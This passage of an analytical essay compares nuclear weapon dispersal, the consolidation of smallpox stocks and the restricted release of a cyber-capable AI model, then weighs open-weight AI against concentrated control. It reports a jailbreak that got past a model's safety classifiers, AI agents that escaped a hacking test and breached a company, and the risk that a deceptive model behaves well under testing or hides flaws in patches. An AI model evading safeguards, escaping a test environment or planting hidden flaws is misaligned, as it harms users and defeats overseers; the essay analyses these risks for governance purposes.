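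Much of this was theory. Sagan said in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017) that the exchange with Bunn made them both realise how little good evidence there was about insiders, which led them to collect real cases. Bunn had also suggested using mock attacks on nuclear plants to measure how well guard forces of different sizes perform.

### What the record can show

Supporters of dispersed forces can reply that the strategy worked. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, and no weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident. McNamara was deeply alarmed by Goldsboro, but he also believed that a "more stable balance of terror" would exist if both sides could survive a first strike and retaliate. The Lexington Institute's *How Cutting Nuclear Arsenals Can Make World War Three More Likely* makes a related argument against some arms reductions, because fewer targets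 could make a surprise attack more tempting.

This reply is somewhat persuasive. Soviet leaders noticed the bombers, and the premier, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote respectfully about how many SAC had kept in the air during the Cuban crisis. But nobody knows whether he would have attacked if they had been on the ground. The Soviet Union did not attack after the flights ended in 1968 either, so by then other forces were probably enough to deter it. The flights may still have been necessary in 1961, when the United States had fewer missiles.

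The present mix of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines may not be the right amount of dispersal. The Cato Institute (2013) argued that the mix grew out of competition between the armed services and that the strategic reasons came later. The institute estimated that keeping a smaller arsenal entirely on submarines would save roughly $20 billion a year and still deter attacks.

The absence of accidental nuclear explosions from 1945 to 2022 is only limited evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of one had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through all 77 years without one would still have been 46%. With an annual risk of 3.8%, it would have been 5%. In the late 1960s US officials set a much stricter limit, an annual risk of no more than one in a million for the whole arsenal. The record is far too short to confirm that the weapons met this limit.

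The crashes provide more direct but limited evidence. The five bombers lost on airborne alert carried 14 weapons, none of which produced a nuclear explosion. If each weapon had independently had a 5% chance of producing one, there would still have been a 49% chance that none did. Being confident that the risk was much lower therefore requires understanding how the weapons fail. At Goldsboro, one safety device worked as designed, which is reassuring, but so much depended on it that the accident is still alarming.

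In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found they could not predict how likely weapons were to detonate in some kinds of accident. According to the National Security Archive's 2014 account, senior officials thought it acceptable to do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually, because no accidental detonation had occurred. This reasoning disturbed the experts, who identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979.

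## Smallpox virus kept in two laboratories

The World Health Organization (WHO) could gather smallpox virus into as few places as possible because hardly anyone wants to use it. Governments disperse nuclear weapons, by contrast, so that they can still use them after an attack.

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, 2026). The WHO says it was fatal in up to 30% of cases, so it is probably not a threat to humanity's survival. In 1967 the WHO began an intensified campaign to find patients, isolate them and vaccinate the people they might have infected. The last known natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and in 1980 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's decision-making body, declared the disease eradicated. The whole effort cost less than two billion dollars (Works in Progress, *How the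 world wiped out smallpox for under two billion dollars*, 2026).

No animal carries smallpox in the wild, and people who recover don't remain carriers. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter written in 1987 for the WHO's history of the eradication campaign, concluded that a stored sample was the only credible source of another case. Preventing the disease from returning therefore meant finding the samples.

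### From 75 laboratories to two

In 1975 the WHO started asking governments and the directors of 823 virus laboratories whether they held smallpox virus. Of the 181 countries it contacted, 176 replied, and the survey found 75 laboratories with stocks. Most kept them to compare with suspicious samples from patients. The true number was somewhat higher, because several laboratories said in good faith that they had none and later found some.

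The Assembly urged laboratories in 1976 to destroy any stocks they did not need. In 1977, according to the campaign group Third World Network, it endorsed a recommendation that only the WHO's partner laboratories should keep the virus. By that July, 57 laboratories had destroyed their stocks or handed them over. The WHO's year-end counts then fell as follows:

| | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 |
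|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories holding the virus | 18 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

An accident sped this up. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox, and she died on 11 September. She had worked one floor above a laboratory that was growing the virus, and an official inquiry concluded that the virus had most likely drifted up through a service duct. Expert witnesses disputed this at the university's trial over safety breaches, and the court acquitted the university. Professor Bedson, who ran the laboratory, took his own life. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox* reports that his death and the press coverage dramatically affected other laboratory directors in Europe. Five of the eight European laboratories that still had the virus gave it up by the end of 1979.

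The Birmingham escape was the third known from a British laboratory in 13 years. The same laboratory was the source of an outbreak of a milder form of smallpox in 1966, and an infection at a London laboratory in 1973 led to two deaths. If 75 laboratories held the virus throughout those 13 years, there was one escape for every 325 years of laboratory operation. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape in a decade is 90% with 75 laboratories and 6% with two. The real rate may have been higher, since this counts only British accidents.

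The remaining laboratories also became much safer. In 1954 two virologists put scabs from a smallpox patient in an envelope, left it in a laboratory cupboard and tested one scab a year to see whether the virus was still alive. The laboratory design the WHO suggested in 1969 was little more than a separate room with a vestibule. By 1979 the American laboratory had airlocks, filtered air, compulsory showers and sealed cabinets that staff reached into through gloves.

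The last known case of smallpox was in 1978. The absence of cases since then doesn't show how much the better equipment helped, because even at the old accident rate, two laboratories would have had a 77% chance of going from the end of 1983 to the end of 2026 without an escape.

### Why two

The two remaining sites were the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a research institute in Moscow. In 1979 the commission that certified eradication had recommended that no more than four sites keep the virus. In 1994 Russia moved its stocks to Vector, a state laboratory near Novosibirsk in Siberia.

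Scientists had a good reason not to destroy every stock of the virus at once. Between 1964 and 1975, several laboratories reported finding viruses in animals that looked just like smallpox. If the reports were right, smallpox could have come back from the wild. Investigators needed smallpox virus to compare with the animal viruses. The best explanation was that smallpox samples had contaminated the animal specimens.

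A single site would have been even safer, but it would have given one superpower the world's only declared stock during the Cold War. The other would probably have refused, or secretly kept some of the virus. With two sites, each country stood to lose if inspections broke down.

The second site also protects against losing the material. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999), the CDC held about 450 samples of variola, the smallpox virus, and Vector 120. Only some of the samples were duplicates, so a fire at either site could destroy strains that the other did not have, though research could continue.

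The stocks therefore need to be both preserved and guarded, and keeping them at two sites is a reasonable compromise. If all laboratories were equally risky, going from 75 to two removed 97% of the expected escapes. Closing one of the remaining two would remove only about 1% of the original number, although that is half of the escapes still expected.

### Forgotten vials and an explosion

In June 2014, a US Food and Drug Administration researcher found old vials of smallpox while clearing out a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland. The discovery led to investigations by Congress, the CDC and the FBI, according to Grens's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*. The Scientist's *Smallpox Vials Found in FDA Storage* reports that there were 16 suspect vials, dating from the 1950s. Tests found live virus in six of them, including a strain that scientists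 had not seen before, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). Scientists then destroyed all the vials in front of WHO witnesses.

For more than thirty years, the official number of holders had been too low. Security in Atlanta did not protect the vials in Maryland, which nobody was guarding. The WHO's survey could find only the stocks that laboratories knew about, so it missed this one even though it belonged to the government of a country that had co-operated. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox* had warned of this. Laboratories rarely empty their freezers completely, and the people who remember what is in them retire. Searchers had already found forgotten stocks in California and Tanzania in 1979.

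A forgotten vial is less dangerous than one in use because nobody is opening it. But these vials had stayed infectious for about sixty years, so it is not safe to rely on lost samples decaying. A secret stock would be worse, since its owner would know what it was and might intend to use it.

On 16 September 2019 a gas cylinder exploded during repair work at Vector, in Russia, starting a fire and burning a worker. Vector said there was no biological material in the room, and there was no sign that any virus had escaped. The explosion is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the smallpox store. But it does show that physical security requires more than guards and locks, because a building contractor with permission to be there can accidentally start a fire.

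People outside Russia also had to rely heavily on Vector's own account. The Assembly requires the WHO to inspect both sites every two years. But the WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no visit to Vector between February 2019 and October 2023, so inspectors didn't return until more than four years after the explosion. Atlanta went three years without a visit during that period. The COVID-19 pandemic probably caused much of the delay at both sites.

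WHO inspectors returned to Vector in November 2025. The Atlanta inspection due in 2026 looked less certain after the United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO on 22 January (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026), but it took place from 27 April to 1 May. WHO (2026) reports that the team found nothing that needed immediate correction. The arrangement has survived the withdrawal so far, but it still depends on the consent of the Russian and US governments.

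### The dispute over destroying the stocks

In 1986 the WHO's expert committee first proposed a date for destroying the virus, October 1987. In 1994 the committee voted unanimously for destruction, and most members wanted it by June 1996. The World Health Assembly postponed it to June 1999. By January 1999 the committee was split: five members wanted immediate destruction, two wanted it after a review in five years, and two wanted to keep the virus indefinitely. The Assembly postponed destruction again so that research could continue. It has since repeated, most notably in 2011, that the stocks should eventually be destroyed, but has not agreed on a date.

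Support for destruction has been strongest in countries that had smallpox most recently. Few people now have any immunity, so an escape could do more damage than the one in Birmingham, where most of those nearby had been vaccinated or soon could be. The vaccine contains a related virus, vaccinia, so nobody needs the smallpox virus to make it. Asher cites a 2010 review for the WHO that concluded the stocks served no essential public health purpose.

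Those who want to keep the virus worry about hidden stocks, and the vials in Maryland made that worry more credible. If smallpox came back, doctors would want drugs that work against it, but developers can't infect people to test them. They test the drugs on animals infected with related viruses instead, and the results can mislead. The Institute of Medicine mentions a drug that works against a different virus in humans but not in guinea pigs or mice. Experiments on live smallpox virus in cell cultures provide a more direct check. Some scientists also object on principle to deliberately making a species extinct. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox* gives this objection little weight because the virus naturally lives only in people, and it makes them sick.

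The argument from drug research is the most persuasive of these, but it should weaken as the research succeeds. In 1995 advisers to the US government proposed keeping the virus for a short, focused programme. They said that if officials could not give the work enough priority to finish within three to five years, this would suggest that neither the research nor the virus was needed. The work has now lasted three decades and has produced results, including tecovirimat, which US regulators approved in 2018 as the first drug for smallpox. That year most of the WHO's advisers thought that vaccine development needed live virus only for studies already approved. They were divided about whether diagnostic tests needed it, but most still wanted live virus for developing a second drug that worked in a different way.

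Mpox, a disease caused by a related virus, has since strengthened the case for keeping the stocks. Countries reported almost 125,000 confirmed mpox cases from 2022 to 2024, according to the WHO, and responded with vaccines and drugs developed for smallpox. Resistance to one of these drugs, tecovirimat, has appeared in a few patients who needed long treatment, which makes a second drug more useful. But past benefits don't show that future mpox research needs live smallpox virus, and the WHO's advisers want to minimize its use in developing diagnostic tests.

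In its latest decision, in May 2024, the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the Assembly plans to review the matter in 2029, or sooner if necessary. WHO's progress report for the 2025 Assembly recommended more research, and the 2026 agenda reproduced by People's Health Movement (2026) had no separate item on the stocks.

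### A virus that exists as information

The expert committee wanted scientists to record the virus's genetic sequence before anyone destroyed the virus. By 1999 the complete genome of one strain was in a public database. This made it easier to give up the samples, but it also meant that guarding them no longer secured everything someone would need to recreate the virus. In 1987, *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox* had already pointed out that biologists could, with considerable and misguided effort, reconstruct it from its DNA.

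In 2015 an independent group told the WHO that technology for building viruses from synthetic DNA had increased the risk of smallpox returning. In 2016 the WHO's advisers learned that researchers had used synthetic DNA to build horsepox, a related virus. A journal published the work in January 2018. Genetic information can also come from outside the two laboratories. Gavi's *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?* (2026) describes smallpox DNA from two people buried in Chile about 500 years ago, but stresses that recreating the virus would take deliberate laboratory work.

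The WHO prohibits attempts to make live smallpox virus from DNA and allows only the two authorised sites to hold more than a fifth of the genome as physical DNA. It relies on governments to write these rules into national law. Inspectors who can count vials in a freezer have no way to count or recall copies of a published sequence.

When a laboratory destroyed its last vial in 1978, the number of holders fell by one. The risk that someone rebuilds the virus, however, depends on how many groups have the skill, equipment and desire to do it. Those groups are far fewer than the people who can look up the genome, so controls on laboratories and materials still help. But the number of such groups can grow as the technology spreads, even if both official stocks remain secure.

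The possibility of building the virus from scratch weakens both sides of the debate over destroying the stocks. Destruction would not guarantee that smallpox was gone forever, but it would also no longer be an irreversible loss to science. It would still rule out an escape or theft from the two laboratories, which has some value because stealing a virus may take less expertise than building one.

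Publishing a genome can also save lives. At a 2021 meeting, the WHO's advisers noted that sharing the COVID-19 virus's sequence worldwide had helped researchers develop tests and vaccines quickly. The sequence was also enough for scientists in one country to rebuild the virus before that country reported its first case.

When people can rebuild something from information, reducing the number of holders works best before that information spreads. Afterwards, it mainly gives people time to prepare. Countries have used some of that time to stockpile an estimated 600–700 million doses of smallpox vaccine. An AI model is harder to contain in one respect, because the model itself is information. A thief who copies its parameters has the whole model and needs only computers to run it, and the original is still there, so its owner may not notice the theft. Even without a theft, a rival laboratory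 may work out how to build something similar.

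## Claude Mythos Preview and restricted release

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, although Anthropic had trained it for general use. The company gave access only to organisations that build or maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

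According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

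The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 others brought the total to about 50, and Anthropic offered the group up to $100 million in free usage. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

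### How the head start is meant to work

Anthropic did not expect to be the only company with such a model for long. It wanted to give defenders "a window of time" to repair flaws before attackers had similar models (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Attackers cannot use a repaired flaw, however good their model is, so a temporary lead could have a lasting benefit.

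To get that benefit, someone has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real and tell the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write a correction, called a patch, and users have to install it. The head start protects those users only if all of this happens before an attacker finds the same flaw. A better model makes the search far faster but helps much less with the later steps.

The partners could use the model but did not receive a copy of it. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one such lapse would be 5% a year with 50 partners and 18% with 200. A lapse need not be a disaster, because Anthropic could notice the misuse and close the account, which it could not do if the attacker had a copy. A small programme is easier to guard, but it leaves out most of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers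 and maintainers that Anthropic thinks will probably need the most advanced tools. At the same odds, a programme that included them all would almost certainly let in an attacker every year.

### How soon a rival caught up

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but it took about three weeks. At the end of April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two runs out of ten and Mythos Preview in three. No earlier model had completed the attack.

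Anthropic still had some lead. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six out of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. This is weak evidence of a difference, because with ten attempts each, two equally good models would show a gap at least that wide about 37% of the time. But the newer version also succeeded in three out of ten attempts on a second simulated network, which no model had beaten before. Both networks were small and had no active defenders, so the results do not show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

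A model's lead over its rivals is likely to be short when abilities grow this fast. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model that can complete tasks twice as long as its rival's is less than five months ahead. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend.

Defenders kept their head start even after the rival model arrived, because OpenAI restricted its model too. It put strict safeguards on the public version and gave a more permissive one to vetted defenders. In September it announced a similar plan for its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Attackers catch up only when somebody with such a model releases it without effective safeguards, has it stolen or uses it for an attack. When that happens depends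 partly on how far models anyone can download lag behind the most capable ones.

Each new company with such a model adds another way for this to happen. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within six to 12 months. In late August it joined OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies in warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Project Glasswing had then been running for nearly five months, and its organisers evidently did not think defenders were ready.

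### How much defenders repaired

Alongside its partners' work, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. Many of these projects depend on volunteers. In its May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to maintainers. Maintainers had patched 75 of them. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

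Anthropic gave some fair reasons for the low number. Software developers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details, and most of that time remained. Anthropic had probably also missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them. But it accepted that the backlog was a real problem, and by November the 90-day period explained much less of the backlog. The table gives the counts that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November for flaws in open-source software.

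| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that Anthropic knows maintainers have patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the reported flaws. If all 629 patches came after Project Glasswing began on 7 April, maintainers patched 21 flaws a week, and at that rate the remaining reports would take four years to clear. The backlog may be somewhat smaller than this suggests, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some of those may be mistaken. However, patches protect only the users who install them.

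These counts include flaws of every severity and flaws found by other Claude models, so they are not directly comparable with the May figures. They also leave out flaws that partners found in their own code, where repairs are probably faster. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview.

Claude Security, a product that scans a company's own code, is an awkward comparison for restricted release. In the three weeks after its launch, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was weaker than Mythos Preview and already public. Opus 4.7 probably missed some subtler flaws, but its users had the staff and authority to fix what it found. For much open-source software, more people to write and check patches would have helped more than a better model. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in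 credits to organisations that help secure such software.

A large backlog of confirmed but unpatched flaws must also be guarded, because anyone who stole the list could attack the software without having the model. Anthropic keeps the details secret until maintainers have had time to act. Until then, it publishes only a digital fingerprint of each finding. Outsiders can't work out the flaw from the fingerprint, but they can later use it to check that Anthropic has not changed its account.

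### A public version with safeguards

On 9 June, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. The public version, Claude Fable 5, and the restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When a Fable user asks for help with cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, separate AI systems called classifiers can intercept the request and send it to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards.

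The classifiers also screen for distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers and uses them to train its own model. A competitor can therefore reproduce some of a model's capabilities through ordinary use, without stealing its parameters.

Containment of Fable 5 depended on both the classifiers and the list of approved users. A universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the classifiers for a wide range of tasks, could give dangerous abilities to anyone who learned it. Outside testers found none in more than 1,000 hours of trying, though AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely and aims to make them require enough time and resources that it can catch them.

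A week before the release, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards strong enough for this and knew of no other developer that did. It may have finished the safeguards in that week, or applied a different standard. Outsiders could not easily tell which, and the company had a commercial reason to release the model.

By October the restricted programme had grown into three levels of access for security professionals, described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The public models still blocked most cybersecurity work.

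### Nineteen days without access

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm without specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

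The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code. If so, the order did little to keep a new ability from attackers, although officials may not have known that when they issued it.

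Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests than before. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fortune (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, but Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

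The order caused limited disruption to defenders because it did not apply to older models. It would have been more disruptive for a hospital or power company that depended on Mythos 5 for its daily security. Keeping OpenAI as a backup supplier might not have helped, because the US government could cut off both suppliers with one order.

Central control also has a safety benefit here. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, Anthropic could have stopped its use worldwide within hours, which nobody could do with a model that people had already downloaded. The power that lets a company stop an attack also lets a government leave defenders without their tools, so it matters who can use it and under what rules. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical evidence.

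### Who decides, and who can check

Restricted release gives private companies a say in who is protected. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with access can offer its customers something that competitors without access can't. Axios also points out that selective access lets the AI companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities away from attackers.

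Anthropic sensibly chooses partners by how many people an attack could affect. It estimates that for most of those in the June expansion, a major attack could affect more than 100 million. But a small hospital that runs unusual software might need help just as badly and never qualify. Governments influence the choice too. In April the White House cited national security in urging Anthropic not to broaden access, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Axios describes. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be better suited to such work.

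Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a broader objection in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but argues that safety measures are allowing a handful of companies to decide who can work on the most advanced AI and what research they may do. He writes that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he allows that the leaders of these companies may mean well.

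Konwinski argues that "safety is error correction". Medicine and aviation became safer because many capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he thinks keeping the best researchers away from the most powerful models makes AI less safe. He proposes a public research commons with enough money, computing power and model access for serious work. This would widen access for researchers without necessarily giving everyone an unrestricted copy of the models.

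The Amazon episode partly supports this view, since outsiders found a gap in the safeguards and Anthropic closed it. It also suggests that companies can get some of the benefit by letting selected outsiders test a model. Error correction works best when mistakes are survivable and people can fix them faster than others can exploit them. The patching figures show that fixes can come too slowly. Thousands of known flaws remain unpatched, and publishing all the details tomorrow would help attackers first. Konwinski's argument is more persuasive for research on a model's safety than for releasing its full hacking abilities.

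The companies' claims are hard to check when most people can't use the model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic disclosed neither the size and design of its June models nor how it trained them. But AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, and the security firms that Anthropic hired confirmed 94% of the possible flaws they checked. These outside checks are good evidence that the model can find flaws, but much weaker evidence about whether withholding it made anyone safer, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done with it in April.

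### A discovery that two companies made

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the findings do not affect the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

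If either Anthropic or OpenAI had found the weaknesses first and told nobody, the other would still have found them. One company's silence could therefore have delayed the spread of the discovery but not contained it. Even if both had stayed silent, others might have found the weaknesses, since, as the statement acknowledges, "American labs are not the only research labs". If five other groups each had an independent 30% chance of making the same discovery within a year, the chance that none of them did would be only 17%.

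The companies have not said exactly when they made their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether they were days or months apart. That gap would be the best available evidence of how much time secrecy can gain. The companies' researchers may also use similar methods, in which case a laboratory with a different approach might take longer to make the same discoveries.

Both companies promptly told the US government, and all three agreed to encourage a faster move to the new standards. The companies are withholding their methods, restricting access to the findings and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. These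 attacks didn't threaten any system in use, so publishing them carried much less risk.

Because of the December announcement, other laboratories now know that there are weaknesses worth looking for. But defenders need a reason to hurry, and this repair is slower than an ordinary patch because every system that relies on the affected mathematics has to switch to something else. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. If any of the weaknesses affects encryption, switching later will not protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

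### Restricting users is not confining the model

Project Glasswing's restrictions mainly limit who can use the model, and vetting users does not address misalignment in the model itself. Anthropic tests for that separately. Its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, in Mythos 5, similar to that of an earlier model. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model capable of deception might behave better when it recognises a test.

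Giving access only to the most important defenders makes human misuse less likely, but it also brings the model closer to the systems where its own misbehaviour could do the most damage. Many of these partners use Mythos Preview to write patches for software that millions of people depend on. If the model were misaligned, it could put a hidden flaw in a patch, which the partner would then distribute to all of its customers.

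The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. Preventing such accidents requires limits on what a model can access, people or software monitoring what it does, and a way to stop it quickly.

Some of Anthropic's newer arrangements limit the model as well as the user. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code without instructing it directly. They receive a description of each flaw and a suggested fix, and a person must approve every patch before anyone installs it. This is closer to the confinement Lampson had in mind. But the protection depends on the reviewer noticing any flaw the model has deliberately hidden, and models of this class can find flaws that people have missed for 27 years.

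## Open-weight models and AI in many hands

When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers, alter it and pass it on. The company gives up the control that let Anthropic switch off Fable 5 worldwide in June. In July 2026, AISI warned in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, withdraw the model or update the safeguards on every copy.

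Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often easily reverse that training. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model seemed to resist trick prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI noted that people who run such a model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

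This independence is valuable to users because an organisation with its own copy need not send private data to a supplier, and no supplier can change or discontinue the model. Hugging Face benefited from this independence after OpenAI's models accidentally hacked it in July. Safeguards on the leading US models blocked its requests for help with the investigation, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Fable 5's safeguards similarly flagged another organisation's request to scan a program for security flaws.

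The same independence means that regulators lose control. If GLM-5.2 turned out to be dangerous, neither Z.ai nor any government could switch off every copy, and nobody has a full list of who holds one. Each download adds redundancy, but it also gives one more holder a model that might be dangerous.

### Many AIs as protection against one

When Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, they presented wide access to AI as a safety measure. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that month that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, much as the well-meaning majority of people restrain the dangerous few. He was more worried about a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a malicious person gained control of it.

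In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and Musk agreed. OpenAI published the emails in 2024.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) made a fuller case for wide access, in response to proposals to license the development of powerful models. It argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insisted on such a guarantee would therefore have to limit most people to a restricted service, while a few companies kept the full model. If AI became extremely powerful, those companies would have a huge advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them.

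Howard expected that advantage to attract people who would steal the weights, bribe employees or seek jobs at the companies to gain power. Others could spend about $100 million to train their own model. He argued that licensing would therefore keep the best AI from the public but not from the rich or ruthless. He preferred to regulate how people use AI, through liability for harm and a duty to disclose any connection between an AI and sensitive infrastructure. He also argued that open models would let far more experts look for threats and work on defences.

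One step in this argument, Howard's claim that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it, now looks weaker. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. Testing is a kind of use, but it is also part of development, so rules that covered only finished products would not have applied to that test.

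More recent supporters of wide access describe a choice between a "singleton" future and a "plural" one. In the singleton future, the most trustworthy people build a supremely powerful AI first, and everyone's safety depends on how well they designed it. In the plural future, nearly everyone has a powerful AI, and safety comes from checks and balances. These supporters expect accidents and misuse in a plural future, but they point out that some of the last century's worst catastrophes came from concentrated power. They want strong evidence, not just thought experiments, before anyone gives up pluralism for safety.

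History gives good reason to fear tyranny, but it is a less reliable guide to a technology that might let one person kill millions. Plural societies have never faced such a technology when it was cheap and available to everyone.

### When one attack is enough

Altman's comparison with human society works only if the majority can stop the dangerous few in time. A large majority of well-meaning people is not enough against a weapon that is cheap to use and very hard to stop. Even if defenders stop 99.9% of attacks, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is 63%. Society can recover from one hacked company, but it might not recover from one engineered pandemic.

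Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a July 2026 post for the company that he worries capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to produce COVID-19 vaccines. Giving defenders the same AI might speed up vaccine design, but they would still have to test the vaccine, make it and get it to billions of people.

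Software is easier to defend because a programmer can write a patch once and copy it to every affected computer at almost no cost. Installing the patch everywhere still takes time, but it doesn't require building a factory.

Howard argues that if AI could help someone make a pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, governments could secure the printers. This would be a big job, but smaller and less intrusive than controlling all the world's computers. It would also make open weights less dangerous, since an attacker might have perfect instructions but no equipment to make the virus. Smallpox controls rely on the same idea now that the virus's genome is public. Securing equipment would work much less well if Amodei is right that widely available materials are enough to make a pathogen, and it would have to happen before someone published a model that could help make one.

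### How far behind open models are

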